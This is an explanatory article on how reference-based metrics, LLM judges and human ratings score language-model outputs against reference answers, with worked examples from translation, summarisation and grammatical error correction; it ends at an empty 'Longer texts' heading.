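# Biased evaluation of generative models against reference answers: why matching a ground truth penalises better outputs

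## How a free-text answer is scored against a reference

Reference-based scoring grades a language model's free-text answer to a question by how closely it agrees with a stored answer, usually one that a person wrote. The stored answer is the reference answer, or reference, also called the ground truth, the gold answer or the answer key. The model's answer is the candidate. The grader turns the question, the reference and the candidate into a score, and can be anything from a few lines of code to a second language model.

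The method treats the reference as the best answer available, so when a model writes something better, the difference lowers its score. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) argue in *REBEAL*, a study of how researchers score translations, that this bias was tolerable while machine translation was clearly worse than human references, but that machine translation is no longer clearly worse.

Suppose a question asks what causes tides, the reference answer is "gravity of the Moon", and a model answers "gravity of the Moon and the Sun". The model's answer is better because the Sun also raises tides, a little under half as strongly as the Moon does. Common grading methods score this answer very differently.

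### Matching words

The simplest grader is exact match, which returns 1 if the candidate and reference strings are identical and 0 if they are not. The program usually removes differences that carry no meaning before comparing them. Following long-standing practice, *BOS Summary* (2026) converts both strings to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. After these changes, the candidate "gravity of moon and sun" still scores 0 against the reference "gravity of moon", even though it is the better answer.

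Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the candidate and the reference as unordered bags of tokens (here, words) and counts the tokens they share. Precision, P, is that count divided by the number of tokens in the candidate. Recall, R, is the same count divided by the number of tokens in the reference. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). With articles removed, the candidate has five tokens, and three of them are in the reference, so P = 3/5. The reference has only those three tokens, so R = 3/3 and F1 = 0.75.

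| Candidate | A fair reader's view | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gravity of the Moon | right, leaves out the Sun | 1 | 1.00 |
| gravity of the Moon and the Sun | right and fuller | 0 | 0.75 |
| the Moon's gravity | right, leaves out the Sun | 0 | 0.40 |
| gravity of Mars | wrong | 0 | 0.67 |

The third answer scores poorly because deleting the apostrophe turns "Moon's" into "moons", which no longer matches "moon". A correct paraphrase scores below a wrong answer that reuses the reference's wording.

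Some datasets store several references per question, and the grader keeps the best score. If the list included "gravity of the Moon and the Sun", the better candidate would score 1. But such lists are short. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) manually checked several models' answers and found that word matching severely underestimated their accuracy, mostly because the models had phrased correct answers differently. Human answers also lose points under this rule. When one human answer to each question in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, was scored against the other human answers, it matched exactly 77.0% of the time and reached 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches occurred because one person included a phrase that another left out, not because they really disagreed about the answer.

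### Matching phrases and meanings

For longer text such as translations, graders often compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The best-known metric of this kind is BLEU. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues explain in *BERTScore* (2019) that BLEU measures the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, using each reference n-gram at most once. It typically calculates this share for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score of very short outputs. With the articles kept, the shares for the tides candidate are 4/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4, which gives a BLEU of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is only an illustration, because BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set. A related metric, chrF, compares runs of characters and weighs recall as well as precision. Under its usual settings, the same candidate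 gets about 0.88.

N-gram metrics give no credit for synonyms. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

Zhang and colleagues' own metric, BERTScore, matches words by similarity of meaning instead of requiring them to be identical. It runs the candidate and the reference through BERT, a language model that turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. For each reference token, the metric finds the most similar candidate token, measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and averages these similarities to get recall. Matching each candidate token to its most similar reference token in the same way gives precision, and the two combine into an F1 score. Scores could in principle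 range from −1 to 1, but in practice they fall in a narrower band, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version in which randomly paired sentences score near 0.

BERTScore penalises "the Moon's gravity" less than token F1 does, but it still penalises the mention of the Sun. The words "and the Sun" have no counterpart in the reference, so BERTScore matches each to the most similar word there, with a similarity below 1, which lowers precision. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a survey of scoring methods, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn that embeddings can also represent two sentences with opposite meanings as similar when they differ only by a negation.

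### Metrics trained on human ratings

A trained metric learns its scoring rule from data. The main examples come from translation, where years of public competitions have produced many human ratings. *COMET* (2020) introduced a metric that uses the source text as well as the reference to score a candidate translation. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), developers take a multilingual language model and train it further to predict human ratings. The widely used 2022 version of COMET returns a number between 0 and 1.

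MetricX, from Google, predicts an error score, so lower is better. For the human ratings behind it, professional translators mark each mistake, with a minor one generally adding 1 to the score and a major one adding 5. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained the latest version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, on some examples with a reference and some without. The same model can therefore do both reference-based scoring and reference-free scoring, which judges a candidate from the source or question alone.

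Suppose the tides answer is a translation from German, and the source reads "die Schwerkraft des Mondes und der Sonne". The human translator left out the Sun, but the machine kept it. A string metric compares only the two English phrases, so it gives the machine a lower score. A trained metric can also use the German source, so in principle it can score the machine's translation higher. But trained metrics can produce odd scores. When Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET blank English-to-German translations, which string metrics score at zero, the average score was 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real system.

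### A language model as the grader

The most flexible grader is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write the reference-based form as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference, c the candidate answer and v the verdict. The verdict covers only whether the candidate is correct with respect to the reference provided.

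The grading prompt sets the scale for scoring an answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers are graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, and not attempted if it neither gives the full reference nor contradicts it. Under a prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge instead compares the answer with the reference and then rates it from 1 to 10.

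The tides candidate's grade depends on how the grading instructions are worded. The candidate fully contains "gravity of the Moon", so under the SimpleQA definitions it is correct unless "and the Sun" counts as a contradiction. One of the worked examples suggests that it might. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play in a World Cup match, the reference is Wout Weghorst, and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is marked incorrect. The extra name is false, whereas the Sun is a true addition, but a judge can tell the two cases apart only by using its own knowledge. A SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026) favours using that knowledge, since it lists adding "a false claim" among the grounds for an incorrect mark. The prompt in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) strongly discourages it, stating that the reference is guaranteed to be correct and that the judge must not question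 it. The researchers found this instruction very important because without it the judge started disputing the problem.

Evaluators often use several graders in sequence. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades search questions by exact match first, then has a judge check only the misses, so that correct answers in different words still count. Evaluators can also widen the reference. For numerical questions, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) stores an allowed range along with the number. In one example, "119k" and "120,314" both pass and "113k" fails.

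### Why evaluators use references at all

Once someone has written a reference answer, it can be used to score any number of models without an expert. Scoring is also repeatable, at least with string rules, which always give the same two strings the same score. Oliva and colleagues note that LLM judges are slower, cost more, and can give different scores when the prompt changes.

A reference also lets a grader mark answers to problems it cannot solve. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Each question has a set of correct answers, and the grader must decide whether the response belongs to that set. Checking this directly can take as much expertise as answering the question. With a reference, the grader only has to check whether the response is equivalent to one known member of the set, which is easier.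 For example, a judge that cannot derive a physics result can still check whether two numbers match. Chandak and colleagues also found that judges without a reference agreed less well with human graders.

Matching a response to a reference can be harder than checking the response directly. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, finding a cycle in the response is simpler than deciding whether the response is the same graph as the reference.

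Matching the reference is equivalent to being correct only when a question has one correct answer, apart from rewording. Wei and colleagues tried to build SimpleQA from such questions. Their question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead.

### The assumptions behind the score

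Reference-based scoring is fair to a candidate on three conditions:

- the reference is correct;
- the reference covers the valid answers, including valid detail;
- the reference is at least as good as the candidate.

Kim and colleagues say that translation scoring assumes the first and third conditions. They add that even an error-free reference shows only one of many valid answers. The tides reference meets the first condition but fails the other two. It is incomplete, meaning that it is correct but omits other valid answers or valid detail, whereas a wrong reference is factually incorrect.

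The last condition matters even when the first two look harmless, because a similarity score is highest when the answer matches the reference. Token F1, for example, is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both answers. The shared tokens can't outnumber the tokens in the shorter answer, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when both answers contain the same words. If a candidate includes the whole reference of r tokens and adds k more, it scores 2r / (2r + k). The tides candidate scores 6/8, or 0.75. The score doesn't depend on whether the addition is true, so "gravity of the Moon and Mars" also gets 0.75.

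The other similarity metrics have the same ceiling. Neither an n-gram share nor a cosine similarity can exceed 1, and a copy of the reference always scores 1, so a better answer can at most tie with the copy. The same is true when a judge returns only "correct" or "incorrect", because there is no grade above "correct".

Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX are a partial exception. They don't have to give a copy of the reference the highest score, so a better translation may outscore it. But they still take the reference as an input, and a poor reference can lower the predicted score.

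### Four reasons for a "wrong" mark

When a grader marks an answer wrong, the error may be in the answer, the grading, the reference or the question. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to identify the cause for answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models). The physicists found that the model was not at fault in most cases.

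In a model error, the question and reference are sound but the candidate is wrong, as with "Gravity of Mars". The score is meant to catch these errors. In a grader error, the question and reference are also sound, but the verdict is wrong, as when exact match rejects "the Moon's gravity". Ansari and colleagues found a grader error in a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6) and the reference was (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the benchmark's rule-based grader gave the answer zero. Graders also sometimes accept wrong candidates.

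Sometimes the fault is in the answer key, because the reference is either incomplete, like the tides reference, or wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes wrong keys that treat depreciation or percentage growth as linear when the process is exponential, so a model that calculates correctly loses the mark.

A question defect is an ambiguity or missing assumption that leaves a question without a single correct answer. "When is high tide?" is defective because it names no port or date. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a metal fatigue question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. Solving it requires a maximum number of load cycles, which the question does not state. The reference answer assumes ten million, so a model that assumes one million, an equally standard choice, is marked wrong.

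It can be hard to tell a faulty question from an incomplete reference. Somebody could defend the tides reference by arguing that the question was meant to ask for the main cause. In that case the reference is fine, and the fault is that the question doesn't specify the main cause. Ansari and colleagues class both faulty references and faulty questions as "benchmark error", but fixing the first requires a new answer and fixing the second requires a new question.

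Their auditors also checked the question and the reference first, and judged the candidate answer only if both were sound. A "benchmark error" label therefore means that the mark was unreliable, and the model may still have been wrong.

The score is measured accuracy, the share of questions on which the grader reports that the model's answer agrees with the reference. True accuracy is the share that the model answers correctly. Bad references can make measured accuracy lower than true accuracy. They can also make it higher, because a model that repeats a wrong reference is marked correct.

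## Finding out whether the model's outputs are better than the references

Reference-based scoring assumes that the reference is at least as good as the candidate. Evaluators can test this by mixing the references with the systems' outputs and asking qualified people to rate them all without knowing the source of each. If raters score a system's outputs above the references, matching the references is the wrong target for that system.

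### Setting up the comparison

1. Draw a sample of questions or source texts and collect each system's answers.
2. Add the reference to the answers, remove all names, and shuffle the order for each rater.
3. Show raters the question or source text, but no answer key.
4. Have them mark the errors in each answer, or rate it on separate qualities such as accuracy and fluency.
5. Average the scores, and use a significance test to see which gaps are too large to be chance.

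Hiding the reference from raters is essential, because raters who treat it as the standard cannot rate anything above it. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly competitions supply most of the evidence on translation, once had this problem. Its Chinese–English raters compared each machine translation with a human one, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021).

Raters also need enough skill to notice the errors that remain in good output. *Experts, Errors, and Context* found that the best automatic metrics agreed more closely with professional translators' judgments than WMT's human ratings at the time did.

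### Scoring errors with MQM

For its most detailed comparisons, WMT uses a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Professional translators read each passage in context, highlight every error, and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Major errors are real translation or grammar mistakes, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral marks record matters of taste. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, score each segment (a sentence or paragraph) as follows:

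score = 25g + 5M + m + 0.1p

Here g is 1 if the segment is too garbled for a rater to mark individual errors and 0 otherwise, M is the number of major errors, p is the number of minor punctuation errors, and m is the number of other minor errors. Neutral marks add nothing to the score. A system's score is the average of its segment scores, and lower is better.

In the German version of the tides example, a rater who sees the source would probably mark the human translator's failure to mention the Sun as a major omission, which carries a 5-point penalty. The machine's translation, which keeps the Sun, would receive no penalty. MQM can therefore rank a candidate above its reference, which a similarity score cannot do.

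Serious errors largely determine how systems rank. *Experts, Errors, and Context* found that counting only major errors, or only accuracy errors, gave almost the same ranking as the full score.

### Where human translations rank

In the 2020 competition, human translations scored clearly better than machine translations. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) reprints the MQM scores, where lower is better. In English–German, the three human translations scored 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, and the best machine scored 2.02. In Chinese–English, the two human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine scored 5.03.

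Kim and colleagues compiled the reference's rank in each later MQM campaign for which WMT released ratings of it:

| Year | Language pair | Reference's rank | Reference's score | Best system's score | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 | 30% and 36% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 86% |
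| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 | 42% and 48% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 32% |

A reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024, when the references ranked 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th. English–German has two references in some years, including 2024, so there are four ranks for three pairs.

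The language pairs changed from year to year, so part of the drop could come from the choice of languages. But English–German, the only pair in all three years, had the same decline, from first place in 2022 and 2023 to sixth at best in 2024. The gaps in 2024 are small, though. The largest, in English–Spanish, is 0.43 points per segment, less than half a minor error. The Japanese–Chinese gap is 0.13 points, which could be noise.

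Whether a model beats the reference can also depend on which reference is used. In 2022, the best English–German system scored worse than one human translation and better than the other. An evaluator who had used only the second translation would have concluded that machines already translated better than humans.

Evaluators could easily have dismissed the 2023 Chinese–English result, in which the human reference translation did not come first. Freitag and colleagues write that the usual explanation for such a result is a faulty human evaluation. They rechecked the marks and confirmed that the reference did contain many errors. It did worst on product manuals, where its error score was 5.17, against 1.28 for the best system.

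Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error. Kim and colleagues caution that this range partly reflects how strict the raters were, since the two pairs with the highest shares also had the most errors in their machine translations. A reference can also have many errors and still be better than the machine translations. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86% of its segments and still came first. Problems of style and fluency were the largest group of errors, and raters almost never called them major. But every set of references also contained material that was not in the source, and raters called about half of those additions major.

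### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The 2025 results are more mixed. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs, 15 of which had a reference. For most pairs, raters used Error Span Annotation, a simpler version of MQM in which they mark minor and major errors without categories and then score the passage from 0 to 100. The paper then groups the entries into clusters separated by a significance test.

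The reference reached the top cluster in six of the 15 language pairs: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese into Chinese. In the other nine, at least one system did significantly better than the reference. Ten systems scored above the reference for English into Chinese, where the best system scored 88.4 and the reference 82.1. The reference scored higher than every system for English into Icelandic, with 87.5 against 77.6 for the best system.

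The Japanese–Chinese reference ranked second in 2024 and alone in first place in 2025. For 2025, the organisers had deliberately picked harder texts, and the systems were different. Translation quality may also vary between language pairs, because different sponsors paid different agencies. A rank therefore applies only to one batch of references on one set of texts, and evaluators who use another test set need to run their own comparison.

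Some of the 2025 ranks are also unreliable. Where several raters scored the same English–Chinese passages, their scores correlated at only 0.23. One person rated all the Czech–German translations, so we don't know how closely another rater would have agreed. In Maasai, even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues add that raters' tastes in style and wording may have lowered some references' ranks.

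*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy, but that system rankings varied between rating schemes. A single overall score hides differences in accuracy because it combines accuracy with other qualities.

WMT changed its references for 2026. On its task page, WMT (2026) announced that it would encourage translators to post-edit, which means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Many language pairs would have no human reference.

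*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic metric to produce an early ranking of the 2026 entries, which suggests that post-editing makes a large difference. Post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. These averages are not directly comparable because the two kinds of translation covered different sets of language pairs. Post-editing may produce better translations, or the metric may give higher scores to text that resembles machine output, and only human ratings can show which is true.

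If post-edited references turn out to be better, evaluators will have more reason to trust them as a standard. But these references will no longer show how well people translate unaided. They may also favour the system whose output the translator corrected, because its wording will be closest to the reference.

### The dispute over summaries

Researchers disagree about whether models have overtaken people in summarisation. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had people compare summaries by humans and large language models on five tasks. The raters clearly preferred the models' summaries, which also contained fewer claims unsupported by the source. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

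The same year, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found that raters scored the references in standard news datasets below model summaries. But those references were weak. When professional freelance writers wrote new ones, raters judged them about as good as the model summaries.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached the opposite conclusion from Pu and colleagues. They compared the human references in five datasets with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. For each of 1,820 source documents, three raters saw the source and all six summaries, unlabelled and in random order, and were not told that one was human. The raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness to the facts, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six.

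The researchers chose these raters from 787 applicants, accepting the 167 whose scores on 20 trial documents had a correlation of at least 0.65 with an expert's on every quality.

Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's summaries on coherence.

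Models may have seen the published references during training, so Liu and colleagues also paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools. Each writer had up to two hours per document. The table gives the human score minus the average model score, first for the original references and then for the new summaries of the same documents.

| Quality | CNNSum (Chinese web novels) | SciNews (research papers for lay readers) | DiverseSumm (several news articles on one event) | VISTA (scientific talks) | EurLexSum (EU law in 24 languages) |
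|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | +0.40, +0.45 | +0.34, +0.43 | +0.38, +0.44 | +0.35, +0.39 | +0.45, +0.51 |
| Faithfulness | +0.34, +0.38 | +0.37, +0.45 | +0.32, +0.38 | +0.29, +0.32 | +0.38, +0.44 |
| Coherence | −0.10, −0.08 | −0.11, −0.08 | −0.06, −0.08 | −0.12, −0.09 | −0.05, −0.05 |
| Conciseness | −0.06, −0.03 | −0.09, −0.05 | +0.07, +0.08 | −0.05, −0.03 | −0.10, −0.07 |

The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in every dataset. It also remained when the models were given different instructions, including to reason first or to correct their own drafts. When LLM judges scored the SciNews summaries, the human lead on informativeness was larger for long papers (0.54 points) than for short ones (0.18).

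A separate fact-check helps explain the disagreement with earlier studies. Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods that split each summary into individual claims and look for evidence for each one. When the methods could search the web as well as the source document, human summaries scored on average 0.04 to 0.13 higher than model summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the methods could use only the source, the human summaries in SciNews scored 0.69, below the models' 0.72 to 0.75. People writing for lay readers had added true background missing from the paper, and the source-only check counted it as unsupported. The tides answer loses points in the same way when it mentions the Sun.

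Liu and colleagues also argue that earlier raters, asked only for an overall preference, let smooth prose outweigh missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 66% to 90% figures also come from overall rankings. Scoring each quality separately may have made their raters more attentive to content, but the studies also differed in models, datasets and raters. The result applies to models available in spring 2026, each given one attempt per document, and newer models may do better.

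Even if the human summary wins 66% to 90% of comparisons, the model's summary wins the other 10% to 34%, counting ties as half a win each. In those cases, scoring by similarity to the reference penalises the better summary. An average rank can't show how often this happens, so evaluators should also count wins document by document.

### What can distort the ranking

Raters may reward prose for being fluent or long. The coherence scores in Liu and colleagues' study show that fluency can favour models even when their summaries contain less. Length probably didn't produce the human lead in that study, because the human summaries were shorter than the models'. In other comparisons, a longer model answer may win for its length alone, so evaluators should report lengths alongside ranks.

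Replacing the human raters with LLM judges introduces a further bias, because a model may favour its own writing. Liu and colleagues had all five models judge 11,499 sets of summaries. When no model judged its own work, the human summary won 70% to 95% of comparisons. Counting each model's verdicts on its own summaries reduced the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness for every model. The human lead over Claude on faithfulness, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points. On coherence, GPT and Gemini moved from slightly behind the human summaries to slightly ahead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that excluding self-judgments does not remove a preference that all the models share.

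LLM judges can also misjudge a reference in a language they handle poorly. Two judges gave the 2025 Icelandic reference one of the lowest average scores of any reference, with one scoring it 15 points below the other. Human raters ranked it alone in first place.

Schemes that only count errors also give no credit for excellent writing, so a dull translation with no mistakes gets a perfect score. In 2025, a researcher with translation experience rechecked nine Serbian translations of 40 English documents, marking especially natural passages as well as errors. The human translation had come behind five systems in the official ranking. When the researcher counted the good passages too, it came third of nine, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better. These are one person's judgments, but they suggest that error counts can understate the quality of a human reference.

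Human writers may also have a different purpose in mind than the raters do. *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) compared peer reviewers' summaries of papers with summaries by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The models' summaries scored higher with human raters and on ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference. The researchers still declined to call them superior, because a writer's aims affect both measures.

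Finally, a reference that loses to a model may be a poor sample of human work. Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, examined three Czech translations that WMT had bought from an agency for its 2020 competition. In one, "Professor Blair Grubb", a vice-principal at a university, became a deputy director at "Blair Brubb University". Two experienced translators then produced a new version, criticising and revising each other's work until neither could improve it. Eleven raters, including professional translators, students and non-experts, scored all four versions, and the new one scored significantly higher than the agency's. If a model outranks an agency's reference, evaluators have good reason to stop treating that reference as ideal, but they can't conclude that the model translates better than the best humans.

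## Checking whether the references leave out valid answers

Even a reference that no model can beat may be incomplete, and the grader will then reject some correct candidates. Coverage, c, is the share of correct candidates that the grader accepts. If the grader never accepts a wrong candidate, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × c

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly will score 60% if c is 0.75, and only 40% if c is 0.5.

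Coverage depends on the grader and the model as well as on the references. A lenient grader accepts more rewordings, and a model that writes in the style of the references will match them more often than an equally good model with a different style.

### Why adding references helps less and less

The obvious remedy is to collect more references. Suppose a faulty sentence has 307 valid corrections. The most popular one attracts 40% of people, six others attract 5% each, and the remaining 300 attract 0.1% each. An evaluator asks M people for one reference each, and the grader accepts only exact matches to these references.

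A correction that people choose with probability p is missing from all M references with probability (1 − p)^M. If the model chooses each correction with the same probability as people do, its expected coverage is the sum of p × [1 − (1 − p)^M] over all 307 corrections.

| References | Expected coverage | Gain per added reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
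| 10 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.0002 |

The first few people usually supply the popular correction, and many later ones repeat a correction that someone has already given. Rare corrections make up 30% of what people write, and even 1,000 references cover less than two-thirds of that 30%.

Real sentences have a similar long tail. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, measured it for grammatical error correction, in which a system rewrites a language learner's sentence to remove the mistakes. They asked crowd workers to correct 52 short sentences, changing only what was necessary. They then estimated that the average sentence had about 1,351 different corrections, including ones the workers had not produced, and that the 74 most common made up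 75% of the corrections people would write.

Choshen and Abend then imagined a perfect system, which always gives a valid correction and chooses among them as people do. With 20 references per sentence, it would match one of them only about half the time, and each extra reference would raise that chance by about 0.004. The true chance may be a little higher, because some of the rare corrections are mistakes. But other workers accepted 78% of even the rarest ones, which still leaves far more valid corrections than anyone could collect.

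The tail was even longer in text simplification, where a system rewrites a sentence in plainer language. A sentence had about 2,636 simplifications on average, and the 111 most common made up 42% of the total.

### How low coverage rewards leaving errors alone

Low coverage can change how systems rank because it doesn't reduce every score by the same factor. Choshen and Abend showed that the penalty, which they named low coverage bias, is largest for systems that attempt difficult corrections. Dividing each system's score by the score of a human corrector, as Bryant and Ng proposed in 2015, therefore doesn't correct for it.

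Consider a system that has found a suspicious phrase. Let d be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, and v the probability that the system can find a valid correction. If the system changes the phrase, it earns credit with probability v × c. If it leaves the phrase alone, it earns credit with probability 1 − d. Leaving it alone is the better bet whenever

v × c < 1 − d

With d = 0.8, v = 0.7 and c = 0.25, a change earns credit 17.5% of the time and doing nothing earns it 20%, so the system would score higher by ignoring a phrase that is probably wrong and that it can probably fix. With full coverage, the change would earn credit 70% of the time.

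Coverage is lowest for errors with many possible fixes, such as a badly chosen word. One learner wrote "This is especially to people who are overseas". One annotator changed "especially to" to "especially true for", and another changed it to "especially relevant to". None of the systems added the missing word, and most left the sentence unchanged. The systems were generally more likely to correct errors with few possible fixes, such as plural endings and the choice between "a" and "the".

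The systems changed far less than people did. Human correctors changed six words in 36 of the test sentences, while no system changed six words in more than five sentences. To test whether low coverage encourages systems to change so little, Choshen and Abend took one system's 100 best corrections for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against the references. As they added references, up to ten, the highest-scoring corrections changed more words. This simulates only choosing among finished outputs, not training a new system, but it supports their explanation.

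A cautious system can even outscore a perfect one. The usual score in this field, F0.5, compares individual edits and gives precision more weight than recall. With two references per sentence, the perfect system would score only 0.42, and two real systems scored higher. By 2022 the gap had widened. Qorib and Ng (2022) found in *Grammatical Error Correction* that the best systems beat humans by a wide margin on a standard test set, although they still failed to correct some classes of error.

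### Writing the reference after the answer

An evaluator can take a system's output and correct only what is wrong with it, instead of trying to list every valid answer in advance. The corrected version, called the closest gold, serves as the reference for that output. Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, tested this with human correctors.

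In one of their examples, a learner wrote that "the actors had a great performance", and the stored reference changed "had" to "gave". The system's tenth-ranked suggestion was "the actors performed very well", which differs from the reference in several words and loses points for each. The human corrector found nothing to fix in the suggestion, so the closest gold was identical to it.

The correctors worked through 100 sentences from each of two English and two Russian datasets. This table gives the results for one dataset in each language:

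| System output | F-score, stored reference | F-score, closest gold | Edits counted as correct, stored reference | Edits counted as correct, closest gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, top suggestion | 58.4 | 77.8 | 84 of 125 | 114 of 125 |
| English, tenth suggestion | 34.9 | 71.3 | 71 of 220 | 168 of 220 |
| Russian, top suggestion | 50.5 | 67.1 | 56 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| Russian, tenth suggestion | 23.4 | 55.0 | 43 of 194 | 110 of 194 |

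Dividing the two counts of correct edits in each row gives a rough estimate of the share of valid edits that the reference covers. In English, the stored reference covered 74% of the valid edits in the top suggestion (84 of 114) but only 42% of those in the tenth (71 of 168). The Russian figures are 73% and 39%. The lower-ranked suggestions made more changes, especially to vocabulary, so they had more chances to include valid edits that weren't in the reference.

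This difference matters when evaluators compare large language models with older systems. An older system trained on reference corrections learns to make the same small edits as the annotators, whereas a large language model often rephrases. Suppose the older system is right 70% of the time with a coverage of 0.74, and the language model is right 80% of the time with a coverage of 0.42. The older system's measured accuracy is then 52% and the language model's is 34%, even though the language model is right more often.

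Rozovskaya and Roth (2026) found a reversal of this kind in *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*. They compared GPT-4 with supervised models, which are trained on annotated corrections, on 14 benchmarks in 12 languages. Paying people to correct every system's output is expensive, so they had two language models, Claude and Llama, write the closest golds. GPT-4 had scored below the supervised models in earlier work with fixed references, but it scored above them in almost every language when measured against the closest golds. The fixed references had underestimated both kinds of system, but GPT-4 more severely.

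### Can language models write the references?

The weak point of the 2026 study is that language models wrote the references that favoured a language model. Claude and Llama may tend towards the same phrasing as GPT-4, and so leave its output alone while rewording the plainer corrections of the supervised models. The study did at least avoid having GPT-4 correct its own output. Rozovskaya and Roth also found that scores from the automatic closest golds correlated well with scores from human ones, whereas scores from fixed references correlated weakly or not at all.

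In a separate test, Östling, Kurfalı and Caines (2025), in *LLM-based post-editing as reference-free GEC evaluation*, had language models correct the output of 12 English grammar correction systems, the learners' original text and two human corrections. The less a model changed a text, the higher the text scored. When GPT-4o saw the learner's sentence along with the system's output, its scores for the 15 sets of text correlated at 0.98 with human ratings.

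The same language models did much worse when they wrote a reference from the learner's sentence alone. The rank correlation with human ratings ranged from −0.28 to 0.56, depending on the model. The benefit therefore comes from starting with the system's output, not simply from having a language model write the reference.

Scores for single sentences are less reliable. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human judgments was about 0.55 for these. In a Swedish dataset where a person had also corrected the output, scores based on the models' corrections correlated with scores based on the person's at 0.28 to 0.58, depending on the model and prompt. The models also changed more than the person did and left far fewer sentences unchanged.

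Evaluators can therefore use automatic closest golds to rank systems, but should not trust them to decide whether a particular sentence is correct. A correlation over 15 sets of text could also hide a moderate bias towards one system. To rule that out for GPT-4, people would have to write closest golds for the outputs of both GPT-4 and the supervised models on a sample from each language.

### Longer texts

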